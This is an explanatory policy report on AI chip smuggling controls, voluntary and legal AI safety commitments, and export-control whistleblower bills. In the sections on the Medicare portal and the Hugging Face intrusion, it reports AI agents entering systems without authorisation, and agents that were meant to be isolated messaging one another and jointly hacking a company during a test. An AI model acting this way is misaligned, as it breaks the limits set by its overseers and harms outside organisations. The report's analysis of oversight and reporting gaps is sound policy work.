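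This can be precise enough for south-east Asia. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply that reaches a Singaporean server in under 20 milliseconds cannot have come from there or from mainland China. A chip in nearby Malaysia should easily reply that fast. Checking locations is much harder in Nepal, one of the places McGuire expects smugglers to move to. Kathmandu is less than 100 km from the Chinese border, so even a reply within one millisecond would not show which side of the border the chip was on.

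Satellite positioning would not solve this, because the signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer explains. Joseph Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that people could route location signals through proxy networks. That would defeat a check that looked up the chip's internet address, but not one that timed the signals, because the detour takes longer.

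A better attack is to extract the chip's key, which Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* may be possible for somebody with physical access to the chip. A small computer in Malaysia could then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose recognising each chip by tiny variations in its hardware instead, and achieved up to 100% accuracy in small tests. If a smuggler needs a laboratory and several days to extract each key, doing so for 32,000 chips is probably impractical. But a single flaw that exposed every key would undermine the whole scheme.

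A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Investigators can follow up on chips that stop responding, but a missing response isn't proof of smuggling, since military and other sensitive data centres often have no internet connection. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure check would be a worthwhile early warning. In the Supermicro case, officials planned their inspection about four months after the compliance team had counted the alleged dummies. Dummy servers could not have signed a response, so a working check might have revealed the problem on the first day.

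The method doesn't show who is using a chip. Hoefer gives the example of a chip in Singapore that may be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location is the same in both cases. If renting outweighs smuggling as heavily as the Institute for Progress forecasts, most of China's foreign computing power will come from chips that are where they are supposed to be.

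### Visits and sworn statements

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let companies verify chip locations by signals, site inspections or sworn statements, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying MIT Technology Review. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the available methods in September 2026 and found that signal delay and physical inspections were the two best, and that signal delay was more cost-effective. It recommended using signals everywhere, supported by a small number of inspections.

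| Method | What it establishes | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | The chip's key is within a certain distance, as often as anyone asks | Extract the key, or take the chip offline |
| Site visit | The machines that inspectors tested were there that day | Install dummies, swap labels, or move the chips afterwards |
| Video inspection | The camera showed what looked like the right machines | Stage the scene or generate it with AI |
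| Sworn statement | Who is responsible if the statement is false | Lie |

Signal checks and site visits have very different costs. IAPS estimates that signal checks would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, according to Transformer. Updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. Even the higher total is less than the price of four of Megaspeed's Blackwell racks. Visits need trained people at every site, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends keeping them for high-risk exports.

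CSET's combination of inspections and signals makes sense because the two methods fail in different ways. An inspector who switches on a machine will notice if it is a dummy, even if someone has used a stolen key to fake its signals. The inspector doesn't have to test many machines. As with sampling training logs, checking 29 at random would probably expose a fraud involving one in ten. Signals cover the months between visits, when somebody could remove the real machines.

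Sworn statements make prosecution easier, although they don't verify anything by themselves. A prosecutor may be able to prove that a signed statement was false without proving where the chips went. In Singapore, where US export law does not apply, the authorities could bring charges only because the accused had allegedly made false statements about servers.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives. A House committee approved it in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that negotiators had attached it to the annual defence bill after the last senator whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December. They had not yet published the final text. Congress still has to pass the defence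 bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The version in the defence bill is set to make the Commerce Department require what Eastland describes as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. This may be looser than the text that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025, which required a mechanism "that permits location verification" within a year of the law's enactment. Inventory monitoring could mean software that counts a company's chips without proving which country they are in. Much will depend on how the department writes the detailed rules.

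Earlier versions of the bill also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, but none of these measures would switch off a smuggled chip. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

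In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Critics also said the original deadline of 180 days was unrealistic, because a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years. Supporters reply that no such change is necessary. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show the necessary keys are already in its processors. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yes, of course we can do it", but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

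A second objection is that the burden would fall on law-abiding companies while smugglers avoided it. This is partly true, since a smuggler can disconnect a chip while an honest company has to fill in the forms. But a law-abiding company whose chips are connected to the internet would have little to do after a software update.

The third is about trust. Foreign customers may not want American chips that report their location, and some may turn to Huawei. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and Nvidia responded that the chips contain no kill switches or back doors. Measuring a delay doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or the data it is processing. But that may not reassure a nervous government when the software comes from the company under suspicion and the results go to the US government.

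### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia itself weakened the first objection in December 2025 by introducing Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The tool estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, which cites a Reuters story.

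On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the US Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

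That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's count, and the customers who installed the tool voluntarily probably had nothing to hide. The new requirement should reach more suspicious buyers, since it describes companies like Megaspeed. But it applies to "some" specialised cloud companies, which may not include a shell company that claims to be buying servers for its own use. Nvidia hasn't said publicly how it would enforce the requirement on a customer that buys through a reseller, or what it would do if a thousand chips stopped replying.

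### The seller's interest

Nvidia knows the most about where its chips go, and it makes money from every sale. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, the bill would have companies hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Nvidia would therefore help decide whether the evidence against its own customers was credible.

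Its record is not encouraging. In 2025 it said there was no evidence of diversion. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the known cases were insignificant compared with the capacity China already had. By then, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) had estimated that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China up to the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

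Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, at least formally, well over a year before the US government listed the company, so a seller can evidently act on suspicion without waiting for an order. But if the later shipments to Megaspeed's subsidiary took place as reported, the decision had less effect than it should have.

Nvidia may have a reason to sell to dubious customers even when demand exceeds supply and others would buy the same chips. A few giant American companies account for much of its business, and ChinaTalk suggests that fear of depending on them pushed it towards Asia's newer cloud companies, whose ownership and financing are the hardest to check.

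Penalties pull in the other direction. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 70 cents on each dollar of chips. If fines are the only thing it cares about, a forbidden sale pays whenever

probability of the maximum fine < profit margin ÷ 2

which here is 35%. A reseller with a margin of 10% would be deterred by a probability above 5%. The fine should therefore discourage middlemen more than the designer, except that a shell company can vanish before anyone collects it. Prison sentences of up to 20 years and the loss of the right to export raise the stakes for everyone, but only if prosecutors can prove that someone acted wilfully or BIS is prepared to cut off a major company.

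Rules that depend on what a seller knows can also reward sellers for not asking questions. The November rule makes this much riskier, because failing to get information from the data centre can now count against the supplier. The rule does less about cases where the supplier asks, the data centre gives a plausible but false answer, and the supplier files it.

Large companies have so far faced little punishment. Prosecutors have charged neither Nvidia nor Supermicro, and TSMC has received no known penalty for the nearly three million chips that matched the design in Huawei's processor. ChinaTalk argues that export controls need a case like that of BNP Paribas, the French bank that paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking US sanctions. Political pressure seems to have influenced companies more than fines have. Nvidia had almost a year in which it could have announced that Fleet Intelligence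 would be compulsory for some customers, but it did so only three days before senators questioned Jensen Huang in public. It also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the board but also to Huang.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the seller run the landmark servers. If BIS or an independent body received every chip's replies directly, Nvidia could no longer overlook a thousand chips that didn't reply, and an informant seeking a reward would have records to support the claim. But supporters of the Chip Security Act could then no longer reassure foreign customers that the government gets no live feed of the data.

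## Who checks whether AI developers keep their safety commitments?

Sales and rental records may show that a developer has a million chips, but not whether it tested a model before release or what it did when a test went badly. Anyone checking a safety commitment needs information from inside the company, and the company usually decides how much to share.

Four sets of promises cover the leading developers: the commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024, the White House Accord of September 2026, the Paris call of November 2026 and the European Union's AI Act, which is the only one of the four that is law.

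### Seoul: promises the companies defined themselves

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to say what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep the risk from its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

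Anyone can check whether a framework exists. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted published policies from twelve companies at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. At the Paris summit itself, companies presented their frameworks in hotels around the city because the official programme had little room for discussing risk, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Governments had also promised in Seoul to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. Transformer's *Leaked* found that the draft statement for the Paris summit built on none of the earlier commitments.

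The promise to stop is far harder to check because the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and can rewrite the framework afterwards. If a company never reports that a model has crossed the threshold, it may have been careful or set the threshold very high. The companies also agreed to give governments and other trusted parties more detail than they published, but no one gained the right to test anything.

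Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and it seems to have faced no penalty beyond the letter.

### "Should" and "will" in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page pledge about the most advanced AI models. No other government is a party to it. The pledge describes four layers of checking. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and a separate internal team tests whether the monitoring works. An external auditor then assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

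A former official of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticizes the accord's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The law requires CFIUS's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The official says any government lawyer would immediately strike out the accord's central phrase, "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The phrase states an opinion, which could remain true even if none of the six companies ever hired an auditor.

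The accord's firmest language comes near the end, where the companies say that they "will meet regularly" to develop safety standards. The meaning of "regularly" is open to argument, but if a year passes without a meeting, the companies have broken the promise, and anyone with access to their calendars can prove it.

This reading is slightly too harsh. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the full passage, which ends by saying of the controls and audits that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that still has no external auditor in a few years will plainly have failed to keep the commitment its leader signed, but it's hard to say when the failure begins because there is no deadline.

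The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer that planned to monitor 5% of its internal AI agents, and did so, could pass the audit.

A legal analysis on Mondaq lists other omissions. The accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and has no rules on who qualifies as an independent auditor or how auditors should test. The companies don't have to publish the reports. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that there is no common testing method, so two companies could both announce a successful audit after very different examinations.

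The closest precedent is a set of voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, which the former CFIUS official considers more detailed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on those commitments using their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Companies may do more than they disclose, particularly on security, so the scores may understate what they did by an amount outsiders can't determine.

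### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the French presidency called their declaration the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. But companies had already made joint AI safety commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

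Published lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but including the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain part of the difference. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

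Developers make two fairly definite promises in the text published by Government.nl. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and they will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The promise to support outside testing is much weaker. The text qualifies it twice, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never given an outside evaluator access could therefore cite its existing practice as grounds for refusing.

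The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment could matter a great deal in countries with demanding standards, but it adds nothing in those without any.

The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about incidents among companies and governments, but they name no recipient, set no deadline, and agree only to explore a new mechanism for cooperation. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and put them in a public repository. That would at least let outsiders compare companies, though each company would presumably decide which results were sensitive.

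Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* compares the reporting plan to an aircraft's black box, which would record an AI system's instructions, tools and intermediate decisions. The declaration doesn't require developers to keep such records. The newspaper correctly notes that there are no sanctions or deadlines and that no international authority can order a shutdown. It adds that a system running on many servers may be difficult to stop. A company could demonstrate its shutdown mechanism in a drill, but nobody has the right to ask for one.

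### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks, have applied to new models since August 2025. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach it in less than ten days.

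The developer must then:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* describes it as responsible for enforcing these rules.

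In August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if a panel of independent scientists issues a warning, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. The developer must provide access, which can include source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying rules, refusing access or supplying misleading information.

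For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €600 million. Suppose that skipping an evaluation lets the company launch a model a month early and earn another €100 million. If it cares only about the fine, skipping the evaluation is profitable on average as long as the chance of receiving the maximum fine is below one in six. Losing access to the European market would probably cost much more than the fine. The enforcement powers are only a few months old, and there seems to be no public case yet of a fine on the developer of a general-purpose model.

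Most of the leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is much more precise than the Act about reporting deadlines. A developer must make a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

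| Instrument | Promise | Who receives the information | Who may test | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model that exceeds the company's own risk limit | The public; governments and trusted parties get more detail | Whoever the company invites | Criticism |
| White House Accord | Four layers of controls and audits | A committee of the company's board | An external auditor, with no rules on who chooses it | No legal penalty |
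| Paris call | Disclose capabilities and known risks; build shutdown mechanisms; support outside testing "where appropriate" | The public, governments and other companies, with no named office for incidents | Qualified independent evaluators, subject to the same qualification | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission or experts it appoints | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |

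### Who gets to look inside?

All four instruments begin with the company's reports about itself. Its staff know far more than any outsider and can describe a problem on the day they find it. But readers of a safety report can't see which tests the company left out, and a year without incident reports could mean that nothing happened, that the company missed an incident, or that it chose not to report one.

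Outside auditors can test some of these claims. Mondaq compares the arrangement to banking and other industries where management is not the only judge of its own controls. Audits are a weaker check when the company selects and pays the auditor and can keep the report private, because an auditor who finds a serious fault may have to choose between staying silent and losing a client. Developers also reasonably worry that full access could expose trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use.

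*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company over a long period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed the company to admitting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The idea resembles the American inspectors who lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. An evaluator who is there every week can ask why a test disappeared from the schedule, or watch how the company uses a model before releasing it. But a treaty protected the inspectors at Votkinsk, so Soviet managers couldn't expel them for writing an unwelcome report. An evaluator who works under a voluntary pledge needs a contract that guarantees access to records and the right to publish. Preferably, someone other than the company would decide whether to renew that contract.

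Government institutes depend less on the companies for money, though their budgets vary widely between countries. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to require access. Governments have begun to share the results. Under a partnership renewed in the autumn of 2026, Britain and Canada plan to exchange information on new capabilities and risks, use intelligence-sharing channels for sensitive reports and explore joint evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The Paris signatories want a wider network of such institutes to make test results easier to compare. Officials can learn more about a model's dangers through these arrangements, but the public won't find out from a report sent through an intelligence channel that a company broke its commitments.

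### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical guidance on subjects such as testing and risk thresholds, and in March 2025 its members announced an agreement to share three kinds of information with one another:

- *vulnerabilities*, such as a technique that makes several companies' models ignore their safeguards;
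- *threats*, such as attempts to steal or misuse a model;
- *capabilities of concern*, such as a new ability that could help somebody build a biological weapon.

This is useful because if a criminal group finds a way around one company's safeguards, the other companies can repair theirs before the group tries them.

But the agreement helps companies deal with a common danger and doesn't require them to judge each other. There seems to be no public case in which the Forum, or any similar partnership, reported that a member had broken a safety commitment. This is unsurprising, because members fund the organisation and volunteer the information, and they would admit less if they expected their admissions to reach a regulator. Airlines and hospitals often separate confidential reporting from enforcement for this reason. The Forum is not set up to enforce safety commitments, so someone else has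 to do that.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own) entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI took between one and three months to find out what its agent had done, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government, depending on when in August it learned. The government heard about it ten to fourteen weeks after the event. A stricter reporting rule would have shortened only the second delay, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Better records of what agents do, and somebody to read them, might have helped OpenAI find out sooner.

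Even the second part was at least twice as long as the five days that the European code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. It is debatable whether the Medicare episode would count as such a breach. Any report would have gone to Brussels, and neither the code nor the Act would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government anything.

The two later pledges would not have helped much. The White House signatories say companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which seems to describe this incident well, but under the accord a company reports to its own board. Under the Paris call, OpenAI now recognises the value of sharing timely information. Australia is not a signatory to either.

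To its credit, OpenAI eventually reported the intrusion, which shows that self-reporting can reveal embarrassing facts. But the report doesn't show how many other agents have entered systems without anyone noticing. To estimate that, an outsider would have to search a random sample of the company's logs.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability.

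On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published separate findings the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not steal the answers.

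Hugging Face could not have established this by itself, because OpenAI held the evidence about the agents' messages and reasoning. Hugging Face's own systems could show only that somebody had broken in and what they had touched. Independent access produced a much fuller account than Hugging Face could have given, and readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI's description alone.

However, the investigators arrived after the intrusion was public. OpenAI had a strong reason to admit them, since few people would have trusted an account written only by the company whose agents were responsible. Nobody had the same leverage in the Medicare case, because the public didn't know there was anything to investigate. If companies admit outside investigators only after a scandal, the investigators will mostly explain violations that somebody has already discovered. Embedded evaluators might find others, provided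 they can read the logs without first naming an incident.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. This was another case of a developer reporting its own incidents months after the first one.

### Are voluntary commitments worth having?

Speed is probably the best argument for voluntary commitments. The White House Accord came less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, while the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2026. Voluntary commitments can also cover companies that would fight a law, and signatories can revise them quickly when the technology changes. Mondaq argues that a general duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to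 build a model.

Voluntary commitments can also prepare the way for legislation. The accord's signatories accept that turning its four layers into law may eventually make sense. If the companies hire auditors now, legislators can learn what a useful audit costs and how much access it needs. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who did not sign in Paris, called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A public promise may even have some unintended legal force. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a company could be punished for falsely claiming that an auditor had approved a model, even though the accord itself is not enforceable.

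The main argument against these pledges is about incentives. The former CFIUS official writes that nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing the limits of their models. The most careful developer bears the cost of delay and loses customers to a less careful one. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he does not object to the content of the Paris call, but that such pledges haven't worked before and won't work without regulators to follow up on them. Altman said at the G7 summit in June that AI safety should not be left to technology companies, according to SecurityWeek.

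Companies can also choose which promises to make. In Washington, Google and Meta have accepted the principle of outside audits, but they made no commitment in Paris about sharing incidents with other governments. BetaKit questions how effective the Paris call can be without the United States and China.

So far, the record supports the critics on anything outsiders can't see. Voluntary promises have worked best where a failure would be obvious, such as a missing document, and even then several companies failed. The sponsors of these promises could easily improve them by adding a deadline, a named recipient for incident reports and a right for evaluators to publish. None of these changes would compel a company that refused, which is why the Commission's power to demand access matters.

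That power also has limits, because the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were running in an internal test. If a developer never releases the model involved, it is doubtful whether the AI Office could make the developer hand over the logs.

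## What protects and rewards employees who report violations?

An employee of an AI company may have read logs that a regulator can't obtain. An engineer running an internal test can see that an agent has broken into someone else's computers, and may know whether managers intend to tell anyone. In the chip trade, a warehouse worker may notice someone peeling serial-number stickers off a server. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, expects useful reports from staff at exporters, server makers and distributors, and from resellers and data centres abroad.

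Insiders can also explain what a transaction was for. An invoice may show that a Malaysian company bought 500 chips, but only someone involved in the deal knows that the company exists to pass them on. Insiders can also be wrong. A clerk who sees chips leave for Shenzhen may not know that the seller has a licence, and an engineer who finds a safety test missing may not know that another team ran it.

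A *whistleblower*, meaning an insider who reports a suspected violation, may lose a job and a career, while the benefits go mostly to other people. The law can reduce the risk by keeping the informant's identity secret and punishing employers who retaliate, and it can offer a reward. The United States has no programme dedicated to export violations that does all of this. The nearest is a Treasury scheme for money laundering and sanctions violations, which BIS already recommends to informants. But IAPS's *Issue Brief* notes that a civil fine from BIS alone doesn't qualify for a reward under that scheme.

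### A report under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would fill this gap. Despite its name, it covers all violations of the main US export control law. Suppose a technician in a Malaysian data centre discovers that a supposedly local customer belongs to a Chinese company, and that nobody obtained the licence that the November rule requires. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the version that passed in May 2026, the report would go through these steps:

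1. The technician reports through a secure government website, or anonymously, perhaps through a lawyer. Foreigners may report on the same terms as Americans.
2. The Commerce Department decides within 60 days whether the report is credible. If so, it must open a formal investigation.
3. It sends the technician an update within 90 days and at least every 90 days afterwards, but needn't confirm that an investigation exists.
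4. If the information leads to a fine, the department may pay the technician between 10% and 30% of the amount it collects.

The sponsors' press release, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), promises updates every 30 days. The original bill included this provision, but the version the Senate passed omits it.

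Informants can stay anonymous while they report, but the department may require a name before it pays. To qualify for an award, they must submit the information under penalty of perjury. Officials have to keep an informant's identity confidential unless a public case requires them to reveal it to the defendant. But they may share identifying information with other US agencies and with foreign police, under whatever assurances of confidentiality the department thinks appropriate, and the technician in Malaysia might reasonably worry about that.

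The information must be new to the Commerce Department, and the informant must volunteer it before any official asks. It can come from the informant's own analysis, so a researcher who finds a suspicious pattern in shipping records could qualify without having worked for a smuggler. IAPS suggests that whoever discovered TSMC's chip inside Huawei's processor might have earned $300 million from a $1 billion fine. Only individuals can be whistleblowers under the bill, so TechInsights could not have claimed the money as a company, although its engineers might have. The former Nvidia employee who spoke to Culper about Megaspeed would earn nothing unless he also told the department.

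The bill excludes federal employees who learn of a violation in the course of their duties, and anyone on the Entity List or two other US blacklists. It also generally denies awards to people who obtained the information through compliance or audit work, or by committing a crime. These people can still collect if they reported the problem inside the company and waited 120 days, if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, or if the case involves conduct likely to cause significant financial harm. IAPS notes that these exceptions may be too broad, because they seem to apply even to someone who stole the evidence.

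If an auditor waits the full 120 days and the department then takes 60 days for its review, an investigation might not start for six months, long enough for two consecutive 90-day training runs.

### What an award is worth

The maximum fine is twice a sale's value, so illegally selling three of the Blackwell racks in Megaspeed's order could lead to a fine of $20 million. The award for reporting it would be between $2 million and $6 million. Two people who reported it together would receive $1 million to $3 million each.

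These amounts assume that the company pays. If BIS collects only $5 million, the award falls to between $500,000 and $1.5 million. If the violator is a shell company that disappears, or a smuggler who goes to prison without paying a fine, the informant gets nothing.

A purely self-interested employee would report only if

probability of an award > expected cost of reporting ÷ size of the award

Suppose the technician expects to lose $1 million in future earnings. A $2 million award would justify the risk only if the chance of receiving it were above 50%, while a $6 million award would need a chance of about 17%. If confidentiality and legal protection cut the expected loss to $200,000, these thresholds fall to 10% and about 3%. Protection can therefore encourage reporting as much as a large increase in the reward, and it also helps informants who never receive an award.

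The bill forbids employers to dismiss, demote or harass a whistleblower for reporting. An employee who wins in court gets the job back, with the same seniority, and receives twice the lost pay plus interest and legal costs. Someone earning $200,000 who wins after two years out of work would receive $800,000 before interest.

### Who pays?

A new Export Compliance Accountability Fund would pay for the awards, running the programme and investigating reports. Any money left after all outstanding awards are paid could go to other export enforcement. IAPS worries that spending it this way would tempt BIS to pursue unjust fines for revenue. It would limit the fund to awards and the programme's core work.

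The fund may also take a long time to fill. Grunewald argues that BIS's existing penalties, with a median of $13 million a year since 1996, adjusted for inflation, would be enough to start the programme. But under the Senate text, the fund receives only fines from cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower's report. It would start empty, so BIS would have to cover the early costs from its ordinary budget, which was $191 million in 2025.

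### Where the bill stands

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is not yet law. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. According to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, the House received it the next day and held it "at the desk", without sending it to a committee. A House committee had already approved a companion bill in April. There seems to be no public report of a vote by the full House on either bill.

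In June, Tom Kean, a Republican congressman, proposed adding his own version to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It differs from the Senate's version in ways that matter to an informant:

| | Senate, May 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Award after a successful report | The department *may* pay | The department *must* pay |
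| Minimum fine | None | Over $1 million |
| Sworn statement required for an award | Yes | No |
| Employee who has told only the employer | Protection unclear | Protected |
| Employer who impedes a report to the department | No separate ban | Forbidden |
| Money kept in the fund | Enough for expected awards | At least $100 million |

After a fine of $800,000, the Senate version would allow an award of up to $240,000 and the House version would allow none. After a fine of $20 million, both versions would allow the same percentages, but only the House version guarantees an award. The Senate version's award is worth little to an informant deciding whether to risk a career, because officials could refuse to pay it.

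The Senate version leaves unclear whether it protects employees who report violations only to their employer. It defines a whistleblower as someone who informs the Commerce Department, but lists reports to an employer among the protected acts. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that similar wording in securities law did not protect a man who had complained only inside his company. The House amendment protects employees even if they never contact the department.

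It isn't clear whether the House adopted Kean's amendment, but the programme could still become law as part of the defence bill. Otherwise both bills expire with the current Congress in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes support in both parties for stricter chip controls, so a new version would probably have a reasonable chance of passing.

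### The securities programme it copies

The model is a whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Congress created the programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. Like the House amendment, it pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when a case brings in more than $1 million.

Grunewald describes how insiders exposed Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, for using billions of dollars of customers' money in its own trading. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016, and two years later the SEC awarded three anonymous whistleblowers $83 million in total, 20% of that sum. By June 2025 the SEC's whistleblower programme had paid out more than $2.2 billion. From the range of percentages that awards can take, Grunewald infers that whistleblowers had contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion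 in penalties. Investigators might have found some of those violations without whistleblowers, so the programme's contribution is smaller by an unknown amount.

Research on whether it prevents violations is limited. Existing studies suggest it has reduced fraud in financial reporting, deterred insider trading and led companies to improve their compliance programmes. IAPS considers this evidence tentative.

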